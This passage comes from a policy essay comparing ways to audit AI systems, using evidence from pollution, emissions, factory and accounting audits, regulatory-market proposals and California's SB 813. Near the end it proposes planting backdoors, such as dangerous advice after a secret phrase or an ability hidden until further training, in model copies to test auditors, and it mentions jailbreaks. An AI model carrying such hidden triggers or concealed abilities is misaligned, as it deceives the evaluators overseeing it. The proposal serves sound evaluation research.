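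There is also some evidence that cooperation helps companies correct their faults. *Code Contingencies* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied the monitoring of working conditions at supplier factories. Factories improved more when the monitoring scheme signalled a cooperative approach or when the auditors were highly trained, and most when both were true.

But a company can help its auditor in ways that also give the company control over the audit. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that audits by the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. An auditor can accept a company's help in finding evidence and still decide alone which records to read and whom to interview.

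The two views do conflict over voluntary audits. If no law requires an audit, the company can refuse to take part unless it chooses the auditor. The auditor must then accept the company's terms or work without its help.

### A trial with 473 factories

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the most polluting plants there needed a yearly audit, and many hired and paid a private firm to do it. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

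Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm. They assigned about half of these at random to the new system and left the rest under the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
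|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | 45,000 rupees ($900) in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced visits to re-check 20% of readings |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also measured pollution at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

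Under the old system, many of the reports were false. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but 59% were over it when re-checked. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the re-checked readings fell in that range. Such a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

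The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Auditors under the new system still reported too many readings just below the limit.

In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%.

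Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings. Re-checks would be weak if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still attract business. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

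The regulator was also willing to act. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. An honest report would probably achieve less where nobody has to act on it, as was often the case with AI audits in 2022.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with companies, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. The companies pay a fixed price for the audit. Having companies pay for their own audits may therefore do little harm if they cannot change the fee or switch auditors.

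### Customers who shop for leniency

In most American states that require emissions tests, drivers take their cars to a private garage of their choice. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing sites in New York State and found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor led a garage to pass roughly one in every hundred cars it would otherwise have failed.

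The researchers allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were other garages nearby. The effect of competition was strongest on older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and at new garages, which needed to attract customers.

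Stricter limits alone do not solve this problem. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

This is awkward for the British and American inquiries, which both wanted more AI auditors. If companies choose their auditors, each new auditor has to win clients, and can do so by being lenient. The comparison is imperfect because a driver gains nothing from a strict test, whereas an AI company that sells to hospitals may benefit from a report by an auditor known to be strict. But the company benefits only if the hospital can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, and CDEI found that buyers struggled to do this.

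Factory audits are closer to this situation because the report matters to the factory's customers, but they can still fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations of the customer's code of conduct per audit. They reported 8% fewer, or 5.9, when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the customer. The study compared audits of the same supplier, so the difference is not simply due to better-run factories being more likely to pay for their own audits.

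An 8% difference is much smaller than the effect in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things. Duflo and colleagues could compare each report with an independent measurement, whereas the factory study had only the violations that auditors recorded. If auditors were equally lenient no matter who paid, the factory study would not detect it.

An auditor may also hope to sell the client something else. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that financial auditors did worse work when their clients were willing to buy other services from them later. Another found that pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold other services to those executives. A third found no such effect on experts' reports to companies facing a takeover. The possible conflict of interest matters for AI because many British firms that offer AI assurance also sell consulting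 and training.

### Whether auditors should rotate

Auditors who return to the same company every year may become too friendly with its managers, or look only for the kinds of faults they found before. In the factory study, teams with at least one returning member reported 4% fewer violations, 6.2 instead of 6.5. This is about half the effect of having the supplier pay. Since this group included any team with even one returning member, replacing only part of a team may not be enough.

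On the other hand, a new auditor has to learn how the company works. The factory study found that more experienced teams reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added less. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses also found about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

The evidence from finance on rotating auditors is mixed. American law requires companies to change the partner in charge of their audit periodically but lets them keep the same accounting firm. When Congress was reforming auditing after Enron, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found few benefits from changing the partner, although companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years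 after a change. This suggests that the new partners noticed old mistakes.

Gujarat had also tried rotating auditors. Long before the trial, its rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the reports were still unreliable. A new auditor who wants more work from the plant or its neighbours has the same reason to be lenient as the old one.

Forcing language model developers to change auditors regularly would be difficult, since evaluators may need weeks to learn a developer's systems and few other teams could replace them. It would probably be better to keep the experienced team and have a second one re-check part of its work.

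### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB, the American board that oversees company auditors, lets companies choose and pay their auditors but inspects the auditors' work. According to CAIA, an association for investment professionals, the inspectors study selected audits in depth and examine how each audit firm controls the quality of its work.

The effect of these inspections is hard to measure within the United States, because the board has to inspect every firm that audits a listed company. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) instead studied foreign companies listed in the United States, because some foreign governments prohibit the board from inspecting auditors in their countries. Auditors whom the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, whether or not their own country had an audit regulator. Countries that keep inspectors out may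 differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. After an auditor's first inspection, its audits of these companies also improved, by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. The auditors seem to have changed how they worked in general, not only for the clients the board was there to protect.

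Inspection can therefore improve audits even when the client pays. The amount of inspection needed depends on how much the auditor could lose by being strict. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor finds a serious fault in a client's model. A strict report would put $400,000 of expected future fees at risk, while a lenient one would bring a $2 million penalty if a regulator found out.

- If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is $200,000. This is less than the fees, so leniency pays.
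- If the chance is 25%, the expected penalty is $500,000, and leniency no longer pays.

The break-even chance of detection is 20%. A regulator could reach it by inspecting more often, or raise the penalty so that a lower chance would be enough. If the regulator also chose the auditor, a strict report would put few fees at risk, and even a 10% chance of detection would be enough. But if the client's future business were worth more than $2 million, the auditor would profit from leniency even if it were certain to be caught. The calculation covers only the financial pressure on auditors, who also care about their reputations and about telling the truth.

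### HireVue and Pymetrics

AI companies volunteered for two audits of hiring software and set the terms. HireVue commissioned one of them from the consultancy ORCAA and, according to Raji and colleagues, controlled the scope of the work. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

Pymetrics, another company that sells software for screening job applicants, agreed to what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". The company helped decide which questions the auditors would ask, and Raji and colleagues argue that this compromised their independence. The auditors, a team from Northeastern University, considered their audit independent. They wanted audits to be practical and constructive enough for more companies to agree to them.

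The auditors have a point, because Pymetrics had no duty to give anyone access. But if a company helps choose an audit's questions, even accurate answers can mislead. An audit might correctly find that a program selects men and women at similar rates without testing whether it selects people who can do the job. In a voluntary audit, the auditor could reduce this risk by listing the questions that the company declined to include.

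### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have those tools audited every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor must be independent, but the employer chooses it. The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

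Few employers published anything at first. By mid-September 2023, Fleischer-Black had found results from only five companies, with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a larger study, *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in discrimination cases.

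These figures do not measure how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to its tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it entirely, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that expects a bad result can try to avoid publishing it by giving the tool slightly less weight, so the choice of auditor hardly matters for that employer.

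The city was supposed to check the published audits. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, describes what the state comptroller found in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

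The comptroller's review shows that re-checks need competent staff. It does not prove that the auditors were lenient, since the potential problems may have been the employers' fault. The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but these do little to deter an employer that does not expect anyone to notice its violations. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training and, in some cases, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

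### Few evaluators and few buyers

Some of these lessons are hard to apply to frontier models. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms were working, so the researchers had many to choose from. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and their skills differ, so a random draw might assign hacking experts to assess biological weapons risks.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more practical arrangement, in which a public authority keeps a pool of auditors and appoints them according to their expertise. Public money and industry fees would pay for both government institutes and outside auditors. The paper bases this proposal on nine existing audit systems in high-risk industries but does not measure how well those systems worked. Developers could not veto an evaluator under this plan, and if they all paid into the same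 fund, no single developer could punish a strict report by withholding money.

The small number of developers makes independence more important. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but an evaluator that works for three developers might lose a third of its income if one left. As in the earlier illustration, the future fees could easily be worth more than any likely penalty.

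Some leading evaluators avoid this problem by not charging developers. The British and American government institutes rely on public money, and METR relies on donations. METR has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Stein and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose their clients and sources of funding, which would help readers judge evaluators that take company money.

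But free access is also valuable, and a company can withdraw it. An evaluator without early access cannot test a model before its release, and its staff will find it harder to keep up with the field. The evaluator therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer even if the developer doesn't pay it. A developer could respond to a critical report by inviting a different evaluator next time. A central fund would not prevent this unless evaluators also had a right to test the model.

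Re-checks may be easier to transfer to language models. If the developer keeps the same version of the model available, a second team can repeat some of the first team's tests without a site visit. Disagreements would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants by the same method. A second team that gets more dangerous answers from a language model may have written better prompts, so the difference would not prove that the first team was dishonest or careless.

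For the same reason, regulators should be careful about copying Gujarat's bonuses for accuracy. If evaluators earned more when their results matched a re-check, they would have a reason to run only familiar tests that a second team was likely to repeat, which would discourage the open-ended search that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. Regulators could pay for accuracy on standard tests and give evaluators a separate fixed budget to look for unexpected faults.

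## Private licensed auditors or government evaluators

In the Gujarat trial, researchers took over the choice of auditor, but private firms still did the audits. A government could instead employ its own evaluators. Mökander and colleagues list five kinds of organisation that could audit language models, and each has an obvious merit and an obvious fault:

| Who audits | Merit | Fault |
|---|---|---|
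| Private firms | Can expand quickly and compete to improve their methods | Want the client to come back |
| A government agency | Has no client to please, and the law can give it power to demand evidence | Hires slowly and may face political pressure |
| An industry body | Knows the technology, and its members can share the cost | Its members may prefer rules that suit them |
| Non-profits | Have no shareholders, and may look for harms that buyers ignore | Depend on donors, and often on the developer's permission |
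| An international organisation | One audit could serve many countries | Governments have to agree on its rules and let its inspectors in |

The categories overlap, since a government can appoint a private firm and a non-profit can depend on public money. Most of the debate is about private bodies that a government licenses and evaluators that it employs.

### Regulatory markets

The most ambitious plan for private bodies is in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one.

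Hadfield and Clark argue that governments struggle to write detailed technical rules for AI. Under Canada's toy regulations, a soft toy fails if its fabric catches fire within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less, but nobody has written an equally exact rule for a "fair" or "robust" AI system. Governments have mostly left the details to standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. They accept this arrangement for products such as steam boilers, because everyone agrees that a boiler should not explode. But people disagree about what counts as discrimination, and Hadfield and Clark want governments that answer to voters to settle such questions.

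Under their plan, the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, work out how to meet it and apply for a licence. Every AI company the law covers must sign a contract with a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulator can write rules, run tests, demand data and fine the companies it regulates. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence. A private regulator would have much more power than the auditors in Mökander and colleagues' plan, who can only recommend changes.

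In one example, a government wants to stop frontier models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. It announces a date by which every developer of a frontier model, open or closed, must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts decides which companies get a licence. At first the experts apply only a general principle: a company's testing should justify "high confidence" that attackers cannot get such help from the model. They decide what this means in practice, reassess the licensed companies often, and may add precise measurements as knowledge improves.

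Hadfield and Clark favor private regulators mainly as a way to attract investment in checking AI. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable because they expect to profit, but few people can profit from better ways of checking it. Requiring AI companies to buy regulatory services would make that work more profitable. Engineers who now do safety work inside AI companies could start their own firms, and investors could back several methods at once. Hadfield and Clark doubt that a government agency would take such risks, even if it hired the same engineers.

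They also think that one private regulator could hold licences from several countries, each with its own targets, so the countries would not have to agree on a single set of rules. Governments began trying to harmonise their rules for medical devices in 1992 and had failed after twenty years, partly because they could not coordinate the changes to their laws. This is a serious difficulty for proposals that rely on an international organisation.

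### What competition would reward

Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the plan, says that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public. The licence would set the quality that all of them had to reach. A regulator that found a faster way to detect faults could charge less and win customers, so it would have a reason to pay for research. Regulators might also report competitors who cut corners. The government might have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

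But a private regulator can also save money by testing less, and its customers may be pleased, as drivers were with New York's lenient garages. Licensing prevents this only if the government can tell that the testing has become less thorough, which is much easier for common harms than for rare ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator oversees cars that drive 100 million miles a year and the government allows one serious crash per million miles. If the regulator meets the target exactly, there will be about 100 serious crashes in a typical year. If there are 150, the government can be almost certain that the excess is not bad luck.

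Suppose that careful testing of language models would let through one biological attack every 50 years on average, and careless testing one every five years. The chance of a year without an attack would be about 98% with careful testing and about 82% with careless testing, so the government would learn very little from one such year. It would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which would require much of the expertise it hoped they would supply. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still have to recruit technical experts and pay for thorough oversight.

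The market may also be too small for private regulators to compete. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI. With so few customers, a regulator could struggle to stay in business after losing one.

Hadfield and Clark conclude from two failures of oversight that private regulators need strong supervision. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were legally protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government supervision. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator was badly underfunded and relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work. A sceptic could reply that governments that failed to supervise rating agencies and aircraft certification may not do better with AI.

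The plan is most convincing for harms frequent enough to count, such as car crashes or unfair hiring decisions, and least convincing for biological weapons. For those, the government could at least test the regulators by giving them models with faults it already knows about.

### California's SB 813

A California bill, SB 813, proposed a related idea in 2025. Under its spring version, the state's Attorney General would have chosen private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to certify AI models and applications. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, said the standards would be public and voluntary, and that developers who failed to meet them could lose their certificates.

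Legal protection was supposed to persuade developers to volunteer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it as civil immunity for harm caused by a certified product. The law firm Pillsbury describes it more narrowly as a defence against certain civil claims. Either way, combining this protection with private certification is risky, because developers would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and if the certifier missed a fault, people harmed by the fault might be unable to get compensation.

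LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that a Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025. Its author amended it in January 2026, and the Senate passed it later that month. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a version in which a new state commission would choose the private bodies, now called independent verification organisations. Companies, non-profits, academic groups and partnerships could apply. After further amendments, the bill passed its final votes on 30 August 2026, by 67 to 6 in the Assembly and without opposition in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

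ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* says the bill directs the state to set up a system for approving these organisations, which will assess whether AI safeguards work as intended. Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must create a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. BSA, the software industry group, opposed them because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

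Xinhua describes duties on the state and the auditors, and mentions neither legal immunity nor a general duty on developers to hire a verifier. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a broad duty on AI companies. If Xinhua's account is right, California has adopted the licensing part of Hadfield and Clark's plan without requiring developers to hire a verifier, and approved organisations will depend on developers who choose to be audited and on any audits that other state laws require.

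### The case for government evaluators

An evaluator can't judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon without knowing which steps are difficult, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. Officials with security clearances can compare a model's answers with classified information. A private firm's staff can obtain clearances too, but sharing the information with more organisations raises the risk of a leak. Developers may also be more willing to trust a government agency with their own secrets.

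A legislature could give a government evaluator the legal right to enter a developer's offices, read its records and test its models. An agency without such a law depends on the developer's permission, much as ARC Evals depended on OpenAI's invitation to test GPT-4.

A government evaluator's budget also does not depend on winning contracts from developers, and a developer cannot replace the evaluator with a more lenient one.

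Stein and colleagues add that governments learn by doing audits. In aviation, health care and other industries, public agencies used what they learned to write more standardized guidance, after which private auditors could take over some of the work. The companies that learn most from their own access may not share what they know, just as oil companies did not always share their research on climate change. This is a good reason to start with government evaluators, even for audits that private firms might do well later.

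The usual replies concern pay, speed, political pressure and capture.

- **Pay:** The salary surveys that Stein and colleagues used put the average American pay of a deep learning engineer at $150,000 to $182,000 in 2024, compared with $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant. An agency that cannot match this may lose people to the companies it evaluates. But Stein and colleagues also note that public agencies have historically managed to build the expertise they needed while competing with private employers. More than 70% of the auditing staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are technical specialists.
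- **Speed:** An agency usually needs new money and new posts before it can expand. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2022, proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to fill a gap in its ability to audit algorithms. An agency can partly solve this by arranging in advance to borrow experts from universities and firms.
- **Political pressure:** An agency may gain powers when the public is worried and lose them when attention moves on. A government that wants its own companies to lead the world in AI may also dislike findings that delay them.
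- **Capture:** Officials depend on the industry for information, meet its staff professionally, and may hope to work for it. They can come to see problems as the companies do.

Higher pay and faster work are better arguments for private auditors than protection from political pressure and capture. Like government evaluators, private auditors may hope for jobs at the companies they examine, and they also have fees to protect. Political pressure would remain under regulatory markets, since the same government would set the targets and decide whether to revoke a licence.

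### How nine industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues looked for conditions under which governments carry out audits themselves. They compared eight American audit systems and the European Union's audits of large online platforms. Many of the things that might matter are hard to measure, so they used rough substitutes:

| Factor | What Stein and colleagues measured |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the relevant ISO standards, and the share still in development |
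| Possible harm to outsiders | Likelihood and impact of an accident in the British National Risk Register |
| Cost of checking a company's claims | How invasive the tests are |
| Sensitivity of the information | How strictly the rules limit who may see it |
| Rarity of the skills | Average salaries |
| Market concentration | An index that rises when a few companies dominate |
| Public concern | Number of Google News results |

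The first four factors make up what they call criticality. They rated each factor low (1), medium (2) or high (3) and averaged the ratings. They then ranked the industries by how far public bodies wrote the audit rules, collected the evidence and judged it.

| Audit system | Average score | Rank for public involvement | Public auditing staff | Same staffing scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 1 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
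| Aircraft safety | 2.4 | 2 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices and software | 2.3 | 3 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | 4 | Left out | Left out |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | 5 | Left out | Left out |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | 6 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | 7–9 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | 7–9 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
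| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | 7–9 | 30 | Under 30 |

Public bodies do more of the evaluation where a failure could hurt many people, the evidence is secret and the tests are difficult. They do less of it for radio devices because there are a great many of them, a faulty one does limited harm, and private laboratories can test them by standard methods while the government checks the laboratories.

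The individual measurements are less convincing. A news search about cybersecurity risks to nuclear plants gave 43 million results, compared with 11.8 million for planes, and it is hard to believe that the public worries almost four times as much about nuclear plants. The method also doesn't settle where AI ranks, because its score depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is and how the industry develops. Its average could be as low as 1.7, between credit ratings and power grids, or as high as 2.9, above nuclear plants.

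### The three-step logic

From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a way to choose an auditor:

1. **Criticality.** Ask how severe and uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to check the developer's claims, and how sensitive the evidence is. If the answers are worrying, the auditor should be a public body or someone it appoints. A developer should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
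2. **Efficiency.** Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them quickly. Private auditors become more attractive when there are many audits to do and the evidence is not sensitive.
3. **Suitable auditor.** Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

The logic gives different results for three audits of the same developer:

| | Governance review | Black-box benchmark | White-box test for help with biological weapons |
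|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Mature, and mostly based on documents | Standardised and largely automated | Unsettled, and needs experts in both biology and AI |
| Sensitive evidence | Usually little | Little | The model's internals, and possibly a route to a weapon |
| Staff needed to collect evidence | 1–3 people for 2–8 weeks to examine quality management | 1–3 people for a week | 10–100 people for a month |
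| Suitable auditor | Private firm under public oversight | Private firm under public oversight | Government evaluators, or specialists the government appoints |

The governance review has fairly low criticality because auditors already do similar work in other industries and leaked documents would seldom endanger the public. Private auditors are the efficient choice because many firms have the skills. Stein and colleagues want the government to accredit these auditors and penalise poor work.

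A private firm is also well suited to running the benchmark, as long as the questions stay secret. Dividing the audit into stages can help here. For example, a government biologist could write questions about dangerous pathogens, a private firm could run them on the model, and the government could judge the answers.

Every sign of criticality favors using government evaluators for the white-box test. The harm could be enormous, the methods are new, and a terrorist might learn from a leaked report what to ask the model. Few companies train frontier models, so a government agency could test them all even if it works more slowly than a private firm. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, government-appointed outside experts, and senior staff from the developer. The developer's staff could save the team a lot of time but should not vote on the conclusion.

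This is almost the same test that Hadfield and Clark chose for their private market. In their favor, private expertise already exists. Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to study how its models might speed up work on biological weapons. This shows that a private firm can do the work, but not that the developer should choose the firm. The government could appoint a firm like Gryphon and give its staff clearances, which would use private skills without creating a market where developers can look for the most lenient evaluator.

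### How many evaluators a government would need

Stein and colleagues estimate, by two methods, that a country with a large AI industry would need hundreds of public auditing staff if the risks turn out to be high.

Stein and colleagues first took the number of staff per dollar of revenue in other industries and applied it to an American AI industry worth $25 billion. The resulting estimates range from fewer than 30 people to 2,000. The highest comes from multiplying a count of about 40 nuclear cybersecurity officials by 30 to 50, so a small error in that count would change the estimate considerably. Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of auditing needed, as they acknowledge. If a company sells twice as much access to the same model, evaluators do not have twice as many models to test.

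They also asked 11 people with experience of auditing advanced AI how much work each kind of test would take. Three each worked at AI companies, regulators and non-profits, and two at universities. For each of four demanding kinds of test, including expert red-teaming and studies of how people use the model, the estimate was 10 to 100 people for a month. All four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model, so an agency that tested ten models a year would need 33 to 333 full-time staff for these tests alone. That is consistent with "hundreds", but the range is so wide that a government should probably start near the lower end and expand as it learns how long the work takes.

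### What the comparison cannot show

Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the audits work, so they had to assume, following the economist Claude Ménard, that a system works well when the auditor's strengths suit the conditions of the industry. But the systems may have developed for other reasons, such as lobbying, a famous accident, or the skills a particular agency happened to have, so a government that copied the usual arrangement could get a bad one.

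An audit can look more public than it is when judged by who is officially responsible for it, as in aviation. Stein and colleagues rank aviation second for public involvement and use it as one of their models for auditing frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark use the 737 MAX as a warning about relying on companies to certify their own systems. Both descriptions have some truth, because the regulator was legally responsible while Boeing did much of the checking.

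### Licences, accreditation and training

Private and public auditors both need to be competent, and governments often try to ensure this with licences. The evidence that Raji and colleagues collected gives little reason to rely on licences. Several studies found that the strictness of licensing rules made no meaningful difference to the quality of accountants. Stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' dental health on average. One study of teachers linked stricter rules to a wider spread in pupils' test scores, and others found no effect on scores.

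These licences mostly test people before they start work. A registry of AI auditors that asked only for qualifications might have equally little effect. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, however, a regulator could lose its licence over bad results. The FDA can already withdraw accreditation from a private food auditor that certifies a supplier that later causes an outbreak of illness, or that refuses to show the FDA its records. But outbreaks, like car crashes, happen often enough to expose a careless auditor, and AI catastrophes would be too rare to do so.

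The evidence for inspecting auditors' work is better. One study in Raji and colleagues' review found that PCAOB inspections worked by driving weaker auditors out of the market. This finding somewhat supports regulatory markets, since it suggests that competition can reward quality when a competent public body checks the work.

Common standards can also help. When Belgium moved to more rule-based procedures for financial audits, auditors made fewer errors and became more independent.

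The evidence for training is some of the strongest because it comes from a randomised trial, in which food inspectors became more accurate and consistent after training and peer review. Government inspection can also be inconsistent. A study of restaurant grading in ten American jurisdictions found inflated and inconsistent grades, and grading drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. An AI agency, like a private firm, would need to have its evaluators judge some of the same evidence separately and compare their conclusions.

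Raji and colleagues favoured accreditation over licensing in 2022, partly because they doubted that government agencies could soon inspect AI on the necessary scale. Accreditation would also still allow a regulator to supervise the auditors. Their argument is strongest for ordinary products, which are far too numerous for one agency to inspect, and weaker for frontier models, because there are so few.

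### Testing the same model twice

Stein and colleagues call for research into whether the design of an audit system affects how well it works. The most direct method would be to give government and private teams the same model, access and amount of time.

Researchers could plant faults in copies of an open model so that they would know what the teams should find. One copy might give dangerous advice after a secret phrase, for instance, and another might hide an ability until somebody trained it further. Researchers would need enough faults to distinguish a real difference between teams from chance. If government teams found 14 of 20 faults and private teams found 10, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it probably wouldn't be if they found 140 and 100 of 200. The researchers should also record false alarms, cost and time, because a slightly less thorough team might be the better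 choice if it could test three times as many models.

The trial should include two groups of private firms, one that developers choose and one that the government appoints. If the appointed firms do as well as the government's own staff and the developers' choices do worse, the problem is who chooses the auditor, and governments can use private firms as long as they choose them. If both groups miss faults that only people with classified knowledge can find, that would be evidence for keeping tests for those faults inside government.

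Private firms may be stricter than usual when they know researchers are watching. To measure the effect of commercial pressure, a regulator would have to let real audits go ahead as normal and have a government team repeat a random sample without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

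## Who may publish findings, and what protects them

A second team can re-check an audit only if it can read the first team's report. The proposals of 2022 and 2023 differed on who else should read it. Mökander and colleagues would usually keep governance reports private and publish summaries of application audits, while Raji and colleagues would list every audit in a register. The difference matters most when a governance audit goes badly, because the company could usually keep the report to itself under the first plan, but outsiders would at least know that it existed under the second.

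### Time to correct a fault

Raji and colleagues favour "restricted transparency", their term for a middle course between secrecy and full publication. Their main example is the PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms and keeps the defects it finds private if the firm corrects them within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to act quickly, and the public learns about the defects they leave uncorrected. The FDA restricts publication differently. It releases nothing about a new high-risk medical device until it has decided whether to approve it, and then publishes a summary without the confidential material.

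A year is too long to withhold findings about a language model, because the developer may have replaced the model by then, and its customers would have relied on the faulty one without a warning. Computer security researchers who report a flaw usually withhold the details for about 90 days, which is a better starting point. Under the accounting rule, the public also can't see how often a firm makes mistakes, provided the firm corrects each one on time. A register of AI audits could instead publish the number of faults and how long each took to fix, even if it left out the details.

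Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence that publication improves behaviour. A study of food businesses in Berlin found that they complied better with safety rules when inspection results had to be public. Other studies found that similar schemes did not work. One possible reason, suggested by the inflated restaurant grades described earlier, is that customers learn little from grades when almost every restaurant gets a good one. Publication can also hurt a company badly. Shares in the drug company SuperGen plummeted after the FDA revealed that the company had overstated how safe and effective its cancer drug was.

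The evidence about auditors is somewhat more encouraging. In some American states, certain financial auditors must open their records to shareholders, and this has improved their conduct. Secrecy made PwC's factory audits worse, because other researchers and campaign groups could not check the firm's work. This seems the strongest argument for a register, since readers who see an auditor's methods as well as its verdict can notice what it never tested, rather than having to trust it.

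### What secrecy protects

Some details are dangerous to publish. A jailbreak is a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and anyone who reads a working one can use it until the developer blocks it. Published findings could also reveal a developer's trade secrets, though an auditor can usually report a failure without explaining how the model works.

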